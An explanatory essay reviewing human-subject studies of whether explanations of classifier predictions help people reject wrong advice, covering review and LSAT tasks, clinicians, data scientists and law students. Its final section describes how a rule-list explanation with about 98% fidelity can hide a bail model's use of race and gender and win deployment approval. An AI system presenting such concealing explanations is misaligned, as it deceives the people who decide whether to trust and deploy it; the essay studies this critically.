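The explanation influences people equally in every row, yet a researcher would report that it helped with the 95% model, had no effect with the 84% model, and did harm with the 65% model. The break-even point is 83.3%, where the model is right five times for every time it is wrong. So Bansal and colleagues could have found no effect on accuracy even if the explanations influenced people, and a study with a more accurate model could find a benefit even if the explanations did not help people catch errors.

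The real shifts on the LSAT must have been more balanced than these. Total accuracy did not fall, so people's gains on the thirteen questions the model got right must have roughly offset any losses on the seven it got wrong. A gain of about 5.4 percentage points on the thirteen would offset a loss of 10 points on the seven.

Participants' comments suggest that highlights could mislead people by encouraging them to skim. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said the highlights helped them get through the reviews faster. Bansal and colleagues point out that a hurried reader who reads only the highlights can miss a negative ending.

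### The exception on book reviews

On book reviews, however, people who saw highlights for the model's wrong label were 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on books were easy to spot, since most unaided people got those reviews right. After a few obvious errors, participants may have learned to rely on the model less, however convincing the highlights looked. In written comments, 30% of people in the book task said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. One wrote that they stopped taking its advice "after I got 2 incorrect answers".

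This would explain why highlights did no harm on books, but not why they helped. The people who saw only confidence scores saw the same obvious errors, in the same order and with the same feedback, so they should have become just as wary. Perhaps the highlights made the mistakes look sillier, as the snow did in the husky photographs, but the experiment didn't test that. Bansal and colleagues also describe the book reviews in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the model's errors on books overlapped with people's errors more than in the other tasks, which should have made its mistakes harder to notice.

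The exception may be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues chart the averages for right and wrong advice with 95% confidence intervals. They report significance tests for total accuracy, but none for the differences between groups in these averages. Bansal's doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), describes the experiment again and doesn't report these tests either.

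A five-point difference on eight reviews is less than half a review per person, or fewer than 40 of the more than 700 judgments in a group. If the judgments were independent, the difference would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. But each person made eight, so they aren't independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger. The same caution applies to the harmful effects on beer and the LSAT. All three splits also depend on few mistakes by the model: eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. One unusual review could shift an average noticeably, and recruiting more people would not fix that.

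The evidence for a harmful effect is stronger than these figures alone, because the effect appeared more than once. In the pilot, 150 people judged beer reviews with a simpler classifier, and highlights for its label again helped slightly when the label was right and hurt when it was wrong. Lai and Tan's highlights also made people follow both correct and incorrect labels more often. The abstract's claim that explanations made people more likely to accept advice "regardless of its correctness" is unqualified. This is likely true for beer reviews and the LSAT, but the results for book reviews went in the opposite direction.

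### Written arguments for wrong answers

The LSAT task was the most like consulting a persuasive adviser, because participants read a new argument for the model's answer, while highlights only point to words already on the page. A researcher wrote an argument for every option of every question, including the wrong ones, and kept the arguments similar in tone and length. The model chose an answer and supplied the confidence score, and participants then saw the argument for that answer.

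An invented question in the same style shows what they were up against. A town lowers its speed limit, accidents fall, and the mayor concludes that the new limit made the roads safer. Which fact most weakens the conclusion? One option is that a bypass opened in the same month and took half the traffic away. Another is that some drivers still exceed the limit. Here are possible arguments for each:

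- **Bypass (right):** With half the traffic gone, accidents would probably have fallen under the old limit too.
- **Speeding drivers (wrong):** If drivers still exceed the limit, their behaviour has not changed, so the limit cannot explain the fall in accidents.

The second argument wrongly changes "some drivers" to "drivers". It sounds as orderly as the first, and its tone and length don't reveal the error, so a reader has to return to the option to notice it.

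These arguments don't fit neatly into either of the usual categories. A person wrote them, so they were not sincere accounts of the model's reasoning. Nobody chose them to protect a bad model either, since the same procedure supplied arguments for both right and wrong answers. But the person who wrote an argument for a wrong option knew it was wrong and tried to make it sound reasonable. The LSAT groups therefore tested how people respond to competent arguments written without regard to whether the answer is true.

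Wrong arguments may have been easier to catch, because only the arguments for right answers were based on a published book. The case for a right answer is also usually stronger. But few people seem to have examined the arguments closely. Across all the tasks, only 17 people wrote that they had used an explanation to check the model's reasoning, and such comments were rarer on the LSAT than on the reviews. Bansal and colleagues think this is because arguments about hard questions take more effort to check.

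The participants were not generally careless, since only 35% of workers passed the LSAT screening, which required answering both questions correctly. The screen also showed the model's answer and argument in a separate panel to encourage people to think first. Many said they had reached their own answer before consulting the model. This was less common on the reviews, where the highlights were in the text itself.

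Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT answers to find out where participants lost accuracy. They compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees both a person's own answer and the model's, and always picks the one more likely to be right. They then split the shortfall into the part that comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall and the part that comes from following it on the wrong questions.

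In another invented example, a person and the model disagree on ten questions, and each is right on five. The ideal score is ten. A person who follows the model six times can still score nine by accepting its five right answers and one wrong one. A person who accepts three right and three wrong answers scores only five. Of those five lost points, one comes from following the model once too often, and four come from choosing poorly which answers to accept.

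Guo and colleagues found much the same in the real data. In every group, whether or not they saw arguments, people followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the model's answers on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The estimate of ideal performance is on the high side because Guo and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they were judging, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

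According to Guo and colleagues, people needed help to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues worried about blind trust, and one response would be a general warning that the model is often wrong. But that would make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### Showing both sides when confidence is low

In a pilot, Bansal and colleagues tested a two-sided explanation, which highlighted words supporting "positive" in one colour and words supporting "negative" in another. It did less damage than one-sided highlights when the classifier was wrong, presumably because it reminded people of the alternative, but it was less useful when the classifier was right.

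They therefore combined the two in what they called an adaptive explanation. If the model's confidence was above the median (about 89% on the reviews), participants saw an explanation only for its top answer. Below that, they also saw one for the runner-up. In one example from the book task, the model wrongly labelled a review positive with 62.7% confidence. The screen showed the most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button and the most negative sentence in the other colour. On the LSAT, participants saw arguments for the model's top two options.

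As intended, when the model was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw only its own side. On beer reviews, adaptive explanations also seemed to combine the strengths of the two simpler kinds. They gave better results than one-sided highlights on wrong labels, and better results than two-sided highlights on right labels. These effects were smaller in the other tasks, and again there was no significance test for the split between right and wrong labels. Total accuracy with adaptive explanations did not differ significantly from total accuracy with confidence scores alone on beer (p = 0.31), books (p = 0.28) or the LSAT (p = 0.87).

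Doubt alone was not enough to improve accuracy, because the less confident half of each set of reviews held 18 correct labels and only 7 wrong ones. A review has only two possible labels, so rejecting a correct label is always an error and rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer. If two-sided highlights made people reject all 25 labels slightly more often, accuracy would therefore fall. Accuracy rises only if the rejection rate for wrong labels increases by more than 18/7 (about 2.6) times as many percentage points as the rate for correct labels. On the LSAT, a person who rejects a wrong answer must also find the right one among the other three.

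Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about low-confidence items, and add that people also had to catch mistakes the model made with high confidence. Those mistakes can't have mattered much on the reviews, because each set of 50 contained only one, and catching it every time would have raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Poor highlights might also have contributed to the disappointing result, since participants in the pilot had complained that some made no sense. The main experiment therefore included a version of the adaptive explanation in which a researcher chose one short, convincing phrase for each side. Accuracy was not significantly different from the version with LIME's highlights on either beer reviews (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43). Bansal and colleagues conclude that making explanations as convincing as possible may be the wrong goal, because a convincing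 case for a wrong label can mislead the reader.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

In the review task, the screen showed the model's label and highlights before participants started reading. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this made independent reasoning almost impossible, and suggest that people might do better if they answered before seeing the model's answer. Of the participants whose comments they analysed, nearly half had used the model's answer as a starting point and a quarter had used it to check their own.

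In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used the data to estimate how accurate independent judgments could be. A person and the model each judge a review without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with the answers of people who had worked alone. On book reviews, the procedure was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than showing people the model's label and confidence. On beer reviews, the advantage was 0.3 points, which they treat as negligible.

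The improvement on books is plausible because unaided people were 88% accurate at the task, so a second person was a dependable tiebreaker. Using a second person also takes more work, since they had to judge 22% of the book reviews and 30% of the beer reviews.

Berger and colleagues also measured how well people told good advice from bad, using a method that psychologists developed for detecting faint signals. Take only the cases in which a person's own answer would differ from the model's. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept in those cases, and F the share of wrong advice. Discrimination is then

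d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If people accept 70% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, d′ is about 0.52. If an explanation raises these figures to 80% and 62%, d′ hardly changes. People have become more willing to accept advice of any kind, but no better at choosing.

For the review tasks, H and F are estimates, because nobody answered the same review both before and after seeing the advice. Berger and colleagues inferred them by comparing people who worked alone with people who had the model's help. Across the hotel reviews and a study of skin-cancer diagnosis, they found no clear pattern of explanations raising d′ or making people more willing to accept advice.

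## Clinicians and data scientists working with faulty models

Most of the people who judged reviews and logic questions were online workers with no professional knowledge of the task. A doctor who has read thousands of chest X-rays, or a data scientist who builds classifiers, should be more likely to notice a bad prediction or a senseless explanation. They also more closely resemble the people who would use such systems at work, as do the law students whom Lakkaraju and Bastani asked to judge a bail model.

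An expert who goes wrong with a faulty model may simply have followed its advice, or may have accepted the advice because the explanation made it convincing. To tell these apart, researchers need three accuracy figures for comparable cases: A for experts working alone, W for experts who see wrong advice without an explanation, and E for experts who see wrong advice with one. Then

harm from the advice = A − W

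harm added by the explanation = W − E

If W − E is negative, the explanation helped. Researchers who measure only A and E get the sum of the two harms and can't tell how much each contributed.

### Antidepressants for imaginary patients

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of depressed patients and chose a drug for each one. Five descriptions came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to a machine-learning model. Eight of these recommendations were right and four were wrong.

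Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). A clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. The wrong recommendations were drugs rated 0. One was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

The explanations took three forms. The first, a placebo explanation, stated that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The second listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third gave prescribing rules from two specialists, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Each clinician saw four wrong recommendations, one with each form of explanation and one with none. Clinicians working without advice scored 0.357 on average.

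| Shown with a wrong recommendation | Average score | Change from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.298 | −0.059 |
| Placebic sentence | 0.311 | −0.046 |
| Patient features | 0.262 | −0.095 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.327 | −0.030 |

Only the drop with patient features was statistically significant (p = 0.004), and it was small, at 0.28 standard deviations. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. However, the drop of 0.095 (A − E) includes the harm from the wrong advice itself. Wrong advice without any explanation already lowered the score by 0.059, so the features added at most 0.036 to the drop. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true effect of adding the features could range from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.03.

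The design can separate the two harms, but one case per clinician in each condition gave too little data to measure the smaller one. The drop with the feature explanation was significant and the drop without an explanation was not, but the two drops do not differ significantly from each other, so the comparison doesn't show that the features did harm. The placebic sentence was no better than no explanation at persuading clinicians to choose a bad drug, which is another failure to find the copier effect.

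The clinicians took little of the advice, right or wrong. Always choosing the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost the same as without them. Correct recommendations raised the average only to 0.384, which was not a significant gain. Wrong advice was also fairly easy to avoid, because the screen listed four reasonable alternatives below it.

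Familiarity with machine learning did not make the clinicians more accurate either. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so the more familiar clinicians were slightly less accurate. They also rated the recommendations as more helpful, even though they rarely used them. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of these clinicians may have given the advice little attention.

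### A classifier that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a larger experiment with hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They collected the answers between April 2022 and January 2023, according to *The Hospitalist*. The experiment belongs with the older research because the clinicians worked with an image classifier and heatmaps, although chatbots were in wide use by the time it was published.

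The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure that included laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They handled two cases unaided, six with a classifier's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary by a US government agency.

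The researchers had trained these models to be biased. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own university. The researchers also showed 226 randomly chosen clinicians heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted evidence irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

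Clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. The table gives the changes from that baseline in percentage points, as The Hospitalist reports them.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Here A − W is 11.3 points, and W − E is −2.2 points. The biased predictions accounted for all the measured harm, and clinicians who saw heatmaps lost slightly less accuracy than those who didn't. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not involved in the research, told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians more often diagnosing a condition the patient did not have (lower specificity), as one would expect if they followed a model biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients.

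Later writers sometimes cite this experiment as evidence against explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for instance, argues that explanations can make errors harder to detect and cites the drop of 9.1 points among clinicians who saw biased predictions with explanations, but it omits the larger drop among those who saw no explanations. The experiment instead supports the criticism that the heatmaps failed to do what regulators wanted explanations to do. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic open to review so that clinicians could check it.

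Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers thought the heatmaps were obvious, because they showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

### More explanation and more confidence in lung-nodule ratings

A much smaller study with radiologists gives some reason to think that explanations can add harm of their own. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists rated how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. They saw the ratings of a model that is normally right about 93% of the time, but the researchers chose the nodules so that it was wrong on half.

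For 12 nodules, the screen showed only the model's rating. For another 12, it also showed scores for features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is. For the last 12, it showed the rating, these scores, and example images for each feature. The model computes its rating from these features, so the explanations describe part of its computation, unlike post-hoc highlights from LIME.

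The radiologists were fairly confident in the model's correct outputs however much explanation they saw, but their confidence in its wrong outputs tended to rise with the amount of explanation. On nodules the model got wrong, their own accuracy was about the same with the feature scores as with no explanation, and lower when the screen also showed example images. On nodules the model got right, they were most accurate with both the scores and the images. This resembles the pattern on beer reviews.

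The study has figures for W and E but not for A, so it can address the harm added by explanations but not the harm from the advice itself. Its evidence is thin. Each kind of display produced only 36 judgments of wrong ratings and was tested on its own set of nodules, so a few difficult nodules could account for the differences. Gallée and colleagues report no significance tests and describe the work as a primary investigation. The radiologists also judged flat images without a medical history, which may have made them more willing than usual to accept a well-supported second opinion.

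In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, wrong predictions instead lowered clinicians' confidence, by 0.154 points with an explanation and by 0.056 points without one. Both figures are highly uncertain, so neither study establishes how explanations usually affect an expert's confidence in a wrong prediction.

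### Data scientists and the people aged 38

Doctors may miss a faulty model because, unlike data scientists, they don't know how such models fail. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model with planted problems. The model used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common faults in their work, then built these faults into the data or the questions.

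Five participants examined the model with SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so users can inspect the model directly. Everyone received a tutorial and answered questions about the charts. The researchers leniently counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion or asked for more tests.

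| Planted problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not fit present-day incomes | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Ages of some high earners replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 |

The 11 participants found about two and a half problems each on average. That average may overstate their skill, because the two problems they found most often required little chart reading. One question directly asked whether a model built on 1994 data would work today, and another asked for improvements based on 20 errors. Participants found the other four problems in 11 of 44 possible cases.

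The altered ages show how an accurate explanation can fail to help. Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, which here was 38. The researchers set the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners and nobody else, so being 38 became a sign of a high income. The charts correctly showed a spike at that age. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the same corrupted data, so the result was bound to agree with SHAP, and the participant took the agreement as evidence that nothing was wrong.

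Kaur and colleagues describe such cases as over-trust in the tools. Their study can't show that the tools caused it, because nobody examined the model without one. Without the charts, participants might have found fewer problems, or they might have looked at the raw data and found more. The study measured only how people did with explanations, so it gives no figure for A or W.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw the altered charts were significantly less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, even though the researchers had changed only the explanations. The students who saw boxes around trees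 in pictures of dogs had also doubted the model rather than the explanations.

That doubt had little effect on what people recommended. The two groups rated the model about equally ready for deployment, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated it on the ready side of the scale. Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the scores meant in the explanation of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model.

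People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and give lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and doubts about the model strong, but the correlation was −0.27, so experience accounts for only about 7% of the variation. They had not planned these analyses in advance.

### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Whether clinicians do better with explained classifiers remains poorly tested on real patients. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models, from a search that ended in November 2025. They note the absence of randomised controlled trials. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to groups, but used written cases.

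Four of the 51 studies took place in or close to real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians used a classifier with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, at three medical centres, diagnosis improved significantly. Only six of the 51 experimentally tested whether explanations were safe, for example by including wrong predictions. Of those six, two had good results, two had bad results, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

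Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. They left it out of their main count because its explanations were hand-made. The finding agrees with the X-ray results from Michigan, even though radiologists should be the specialists best at reading a heatmap on an X-ray.

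Some newer results favour explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their accuracy averaged 79.9% with the classifier's label alone and 82.7% with an explanation that named the medical signs behind the label and marked where they were (p = 0.013). The 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanation.

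The dermatologists always saw the explanations in a second round, after diagnosing the same images with the label alone. The second look may therefore account for part of the gain, as it may in the husky experiment. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second attempt could help even someone who doesn't remember the first. The main result also combines images that the classifier got right with images it got wrong, so it can't show whether explanations helped dermatologists reject bad advice.

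*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites work by Senoner and colleagues in which experts who saw explanations were more likely both to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. So the failures with chest X-rays don't hold for every expert task.

Experts can also reject bad advice without much help from an explanation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen showing recommended drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system was not a classifier, and the researchers had invented its recommendations. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 29% of the safe ones. Including cases where they asked for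 a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%.

Eye-tracking suggests that the explanations contributed little. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had usable recordings from 19 of these physicians. The physicians looked at the AI screen much more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looking went to the recommended dose. Each of the four explanations drew about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Every physician saw the explanations, so nobody knows how many unsafe doses the physicians would have stopped without the explanations.

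### Whether more experience helps

The results from Jacobs and colleagues and from Jabbour and colleagues show that professional training does not prevent overreliance. Neither team gave the same cases to laypeople, so we can't tell from these studies how much worse an untrained person would have done.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which Xu and colleagues compared laypeople and physicians on skin diseases. When explanations came with the predictions, laypeople deferred more to the system, while experienced physicians were less swayed by wrong advice. A language model wrote some of the explanations, so the result doesn't come entirely from older systems, but it is still the most direct evidence here that expertise protects against wrong advice.

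Differences among professionals are less clear. In intensive care, physicians with at least five years' experience stopped 83% of unsafe doses and their juniors 79%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the senior physicians, which made up for the gap. Among the dermatologists, the benefit from explanations was unrelated to years of experience, though an earlier study by the same group had found larger benefits for dermatologists with more practice in examining skin lesions under magnification. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians gained the most and experts did not gain significantly.

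Whether experts reject a faulty model's advice may depend largely on how confidently they can judge the case without it. An intensive-care physician knows roughly what dose a patient needs, and the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. The hospital clinicians, by contrast, got about a quarter of their unaided diagnoses wrong, so disagreeing with the classifier gave them much weaker grounds for rejecting its prediction.

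### The error, the bias and the irrelevant evidence

The psychiatric clinicians had some sense of when an individual prediction was wrong, which is different from noticing a biased model or an irrelevant explanation. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 compared with 3.52 on a five-point scale). But they were about equally confident in their own choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

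Bias is harder to see than an error because it is a pattern across cases. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 will be right about those who have it. The hospital clinicians saw six predictions, three of them biased, which is hardly enough to discover a rule about age from the predictions alone. Their failure to notice the bias is therefore weak evidence about their competence.

With the heatmap, the clinicians should not have needed to notice the pattern, since one highlighted patch of irrelevant bone is enough to raise doubt. They still didn't act on the irrelevance of the evidence, and there are several possible reasons. They may have barely looked at the heatmap, as the eye-tracking in intensive care suggests. They may have looked but taken the coloured patch for a rough pointer to the lungs. Or they may have understood it and thought the prediction could still be right,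 which is sometimes true. Accuracy scores alone can't show which of these happened. Jabbour leans towards a failure of understanding, and told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to grasp what the explanation means.

The students who noticed the snow in the husky experiment knew something about both wolves and machine learning. The hospital clinicians knew that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but may not have known that a classifier can learn such a shortcut. The data scientists knew about shortcuts, but some still accepted a jump in income at exactly age 38. None of these experiments varied knowledge of the subject and knowledge of models separately, so it is still a guess that people need both to spot a faulty model.

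Years in the job do not reliably predict either kind of knowledge. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, a respondent with two months' experience of machine learning worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, and realized that they would grow older while the model stayed the same. Another, with four years' experience, saw no "red flags" in scrambled charts.

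## A biased bail model given an acceptable explanation

Many of the hospital clinicians and data scientists missed a fault that was visible in their explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested explanations that left the fault out. Their model used race and gender to advise judges on bail. Two of their explanations matched nearly all of its outputs without mentioning either feature, and most of the law students who saw one of these were willing to deploy the model. Almost everyone who saw the model itself refused to deploy it.

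### Different rules for Black defendants

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge should release only defendants who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 people whom state courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each person, such as age, wages and past convictions. Defendants who had fled or committed a new crime counted as "risky".

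Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all of whom reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They asked the students which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted a model to leave out race and gender, and to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students favoured.

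The model was itself a short rule list so that students could read it and judge it directly. It first checks the defendant's race. It labels defendants who are not Black as risky if they have a prior felony and an active criminal status, and as not risky if they have no convictions. The rules for Black defendants don't use criminal records. They label a Black man as risky if he does not pay rent, and any Black defendant as risky if they have no college education and do not live with a partner. The model classified 83% of the defendants in the test data correctly.

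Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, which were also written as rule lists. The students read that the rules showed correlations, not causes. They then answered yes or no to one question ending "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and wrote their reasons.

| What students saw | Race and gender shown | Favoured features shown | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
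|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of feature | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with favoured features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Every student judged the same model. Fidelity can't explain the differences in their answers, because only 10% of the students who saw the explanation with the highest fidelity trusted the model. The answers varied with whether the explanation included race and gender, and Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the students' written reasons were consistent with this.

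### Why 98% fidelity leaves room for this

Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still hide an objectionable feature uses a case with only two features. One of them, x₁, is a feature that people want the model to use, and the other, x₂, is one that they want it to leave out. The two are perfectly correlated, so x₂ = x₁ for every person in the data. The model B and the explanation E are

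B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The model uses only the prohibited feature, and the explanation mentions only the permitted one. The numbers below are invented.

| x₁ (permitted) | x₂ (prohibited) | Model's output | Explanation's output | Found in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
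| 1.3 | −1.3 | 0 | 1 | No |

The last row would show that the explanation is false, but nobody in the data matches that row. Fidelity is an average over the people in the data, so it is 100%.

Real features are never so neatly matched, and Lakkaraju and Bastani extend the argument to looser correlations. Their result depends on three quantities:

- d is how often the model disagrees with its best simple explanation, with no features ruled out.
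- r is how often it disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the prohibited features.
- a is the extra disagreement that comes from keeping those features out of a simple explanation of that alternative model.

There is then an explanation without the prohibited features that disagrees with the original model in at most

d + 2r + a

of all cases. With made-up values of 1% for d, 0.5% for r and 0.2% for a, the limit is 2.2%, so the explanation has a fidelity of at least 97.8%. The value to watch is r. It is small when the other features give the prohibited one away, as a postcode can give away a person's race.

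An explanation can also have high fidelity just because the model gives most people the same label. Both the bail model and the explanation that 88% of students accepted label a defendant "not risky" unless some rule applies. If the model labelled 95% of people not risky, an explanation that gave everyone that label would have 95% fidelity and explain nothing. The published paper doesn't report how many defendants the model labelled risky, so it is hard to tell how impressive a fidelity of 98% is.

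Technical work from 2019 and 2020 showed that common explanation tools can produce harmless-looking explanations of biased classifiers. Lakkaraju and Bastani knew of little or no earlier research that had tested whether such explanations mislead people.

### How much 41 answers can show

The paper doesn't give the size of each group, and the percentages don't quite fit the stated total. The obvious fractions for the first three groups are 1 of 11, 1 of 10 and 7 of 10, which leaves ten people for the last group. But no number out of ten gives 88%. Seven of eight rounds to 88%, which would make the total 39. Eight of nine is 88.9%, which would become 88% if the researchers had cut off the decimals, and would make the total 40. One or two people may have dropped out, or the figures may contain an error.

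The main finding holds on either reading. If 1 of 11 students accepted the model and 7 of 8 accepted it after seeing the most favourable explanation, Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.001. Combining groups strengthens the evidence. On the same reading, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender would deploy the model, compared with 14 of the 18 who did not, and a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 50,000 experiments.

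The size of the effect is uncertain. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were "9.8 times more likely" to trust the model if they saw the most favourable explanation instead of the model itself. But only one of the 11 students who saw the model itself trusted it. If one more had, the ratio would have been about 4.8, and if none had, it would have been infinite. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 64. The difference in percentage points is a better summary, although it is also uncertain, with a plausible range from about 33 to 91 points.

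Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest that naming the favoured features raised trust from 70% to 88%. Those percentages represent seven of ten students in one group and seven of eight in the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.6. Naming the features may have had no effect.

The study also used only one rule list for each kind of explanation, and the lists differed in more than the features of interest. The model's rules for Black defendants use rent, education and whether they live with a partner, while the explanation that won 88% approval is organised around the current charge and past arrests. Some students may have rejected the model because its rules seemed arbitrary as well as racist. The students had also told the researchers beforehand which features they objected to, so the explanations suited their stated preferences unusually well, although a company that wanted to mislead its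 customers could run the same survey. That survey may also have made the students more alert to race and gender.

The question allowed only a yes or no answer. A student who wanted to see error rates for different groups before deciding could ask for them only in the written comments. The students also did not decide whether to release any particular defendant. The experiment measured their stated willingness to deploy a model, which is closer to trust than to reliance, and did not measure overreliance.

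### Six students who could ask questions

The remaining six students used an interactive version of the explanation software. They could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and the software showed them rules divided by race. Only one of the six (16.7%) would deploy the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that this is much closer to the 9.1% for students who saw the model than to the results for the misleading explanations.

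One person in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, so the follow-up can't show that interactive explanations restore the right judgment. It gives some evidence that these six people trusted the model less than the group with 88% approval did (p is roughly 0.01 to 0.03, depending on that group's size), but the difference from the 70% group could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The paper also doesn't state that the researchers picked the six at random.

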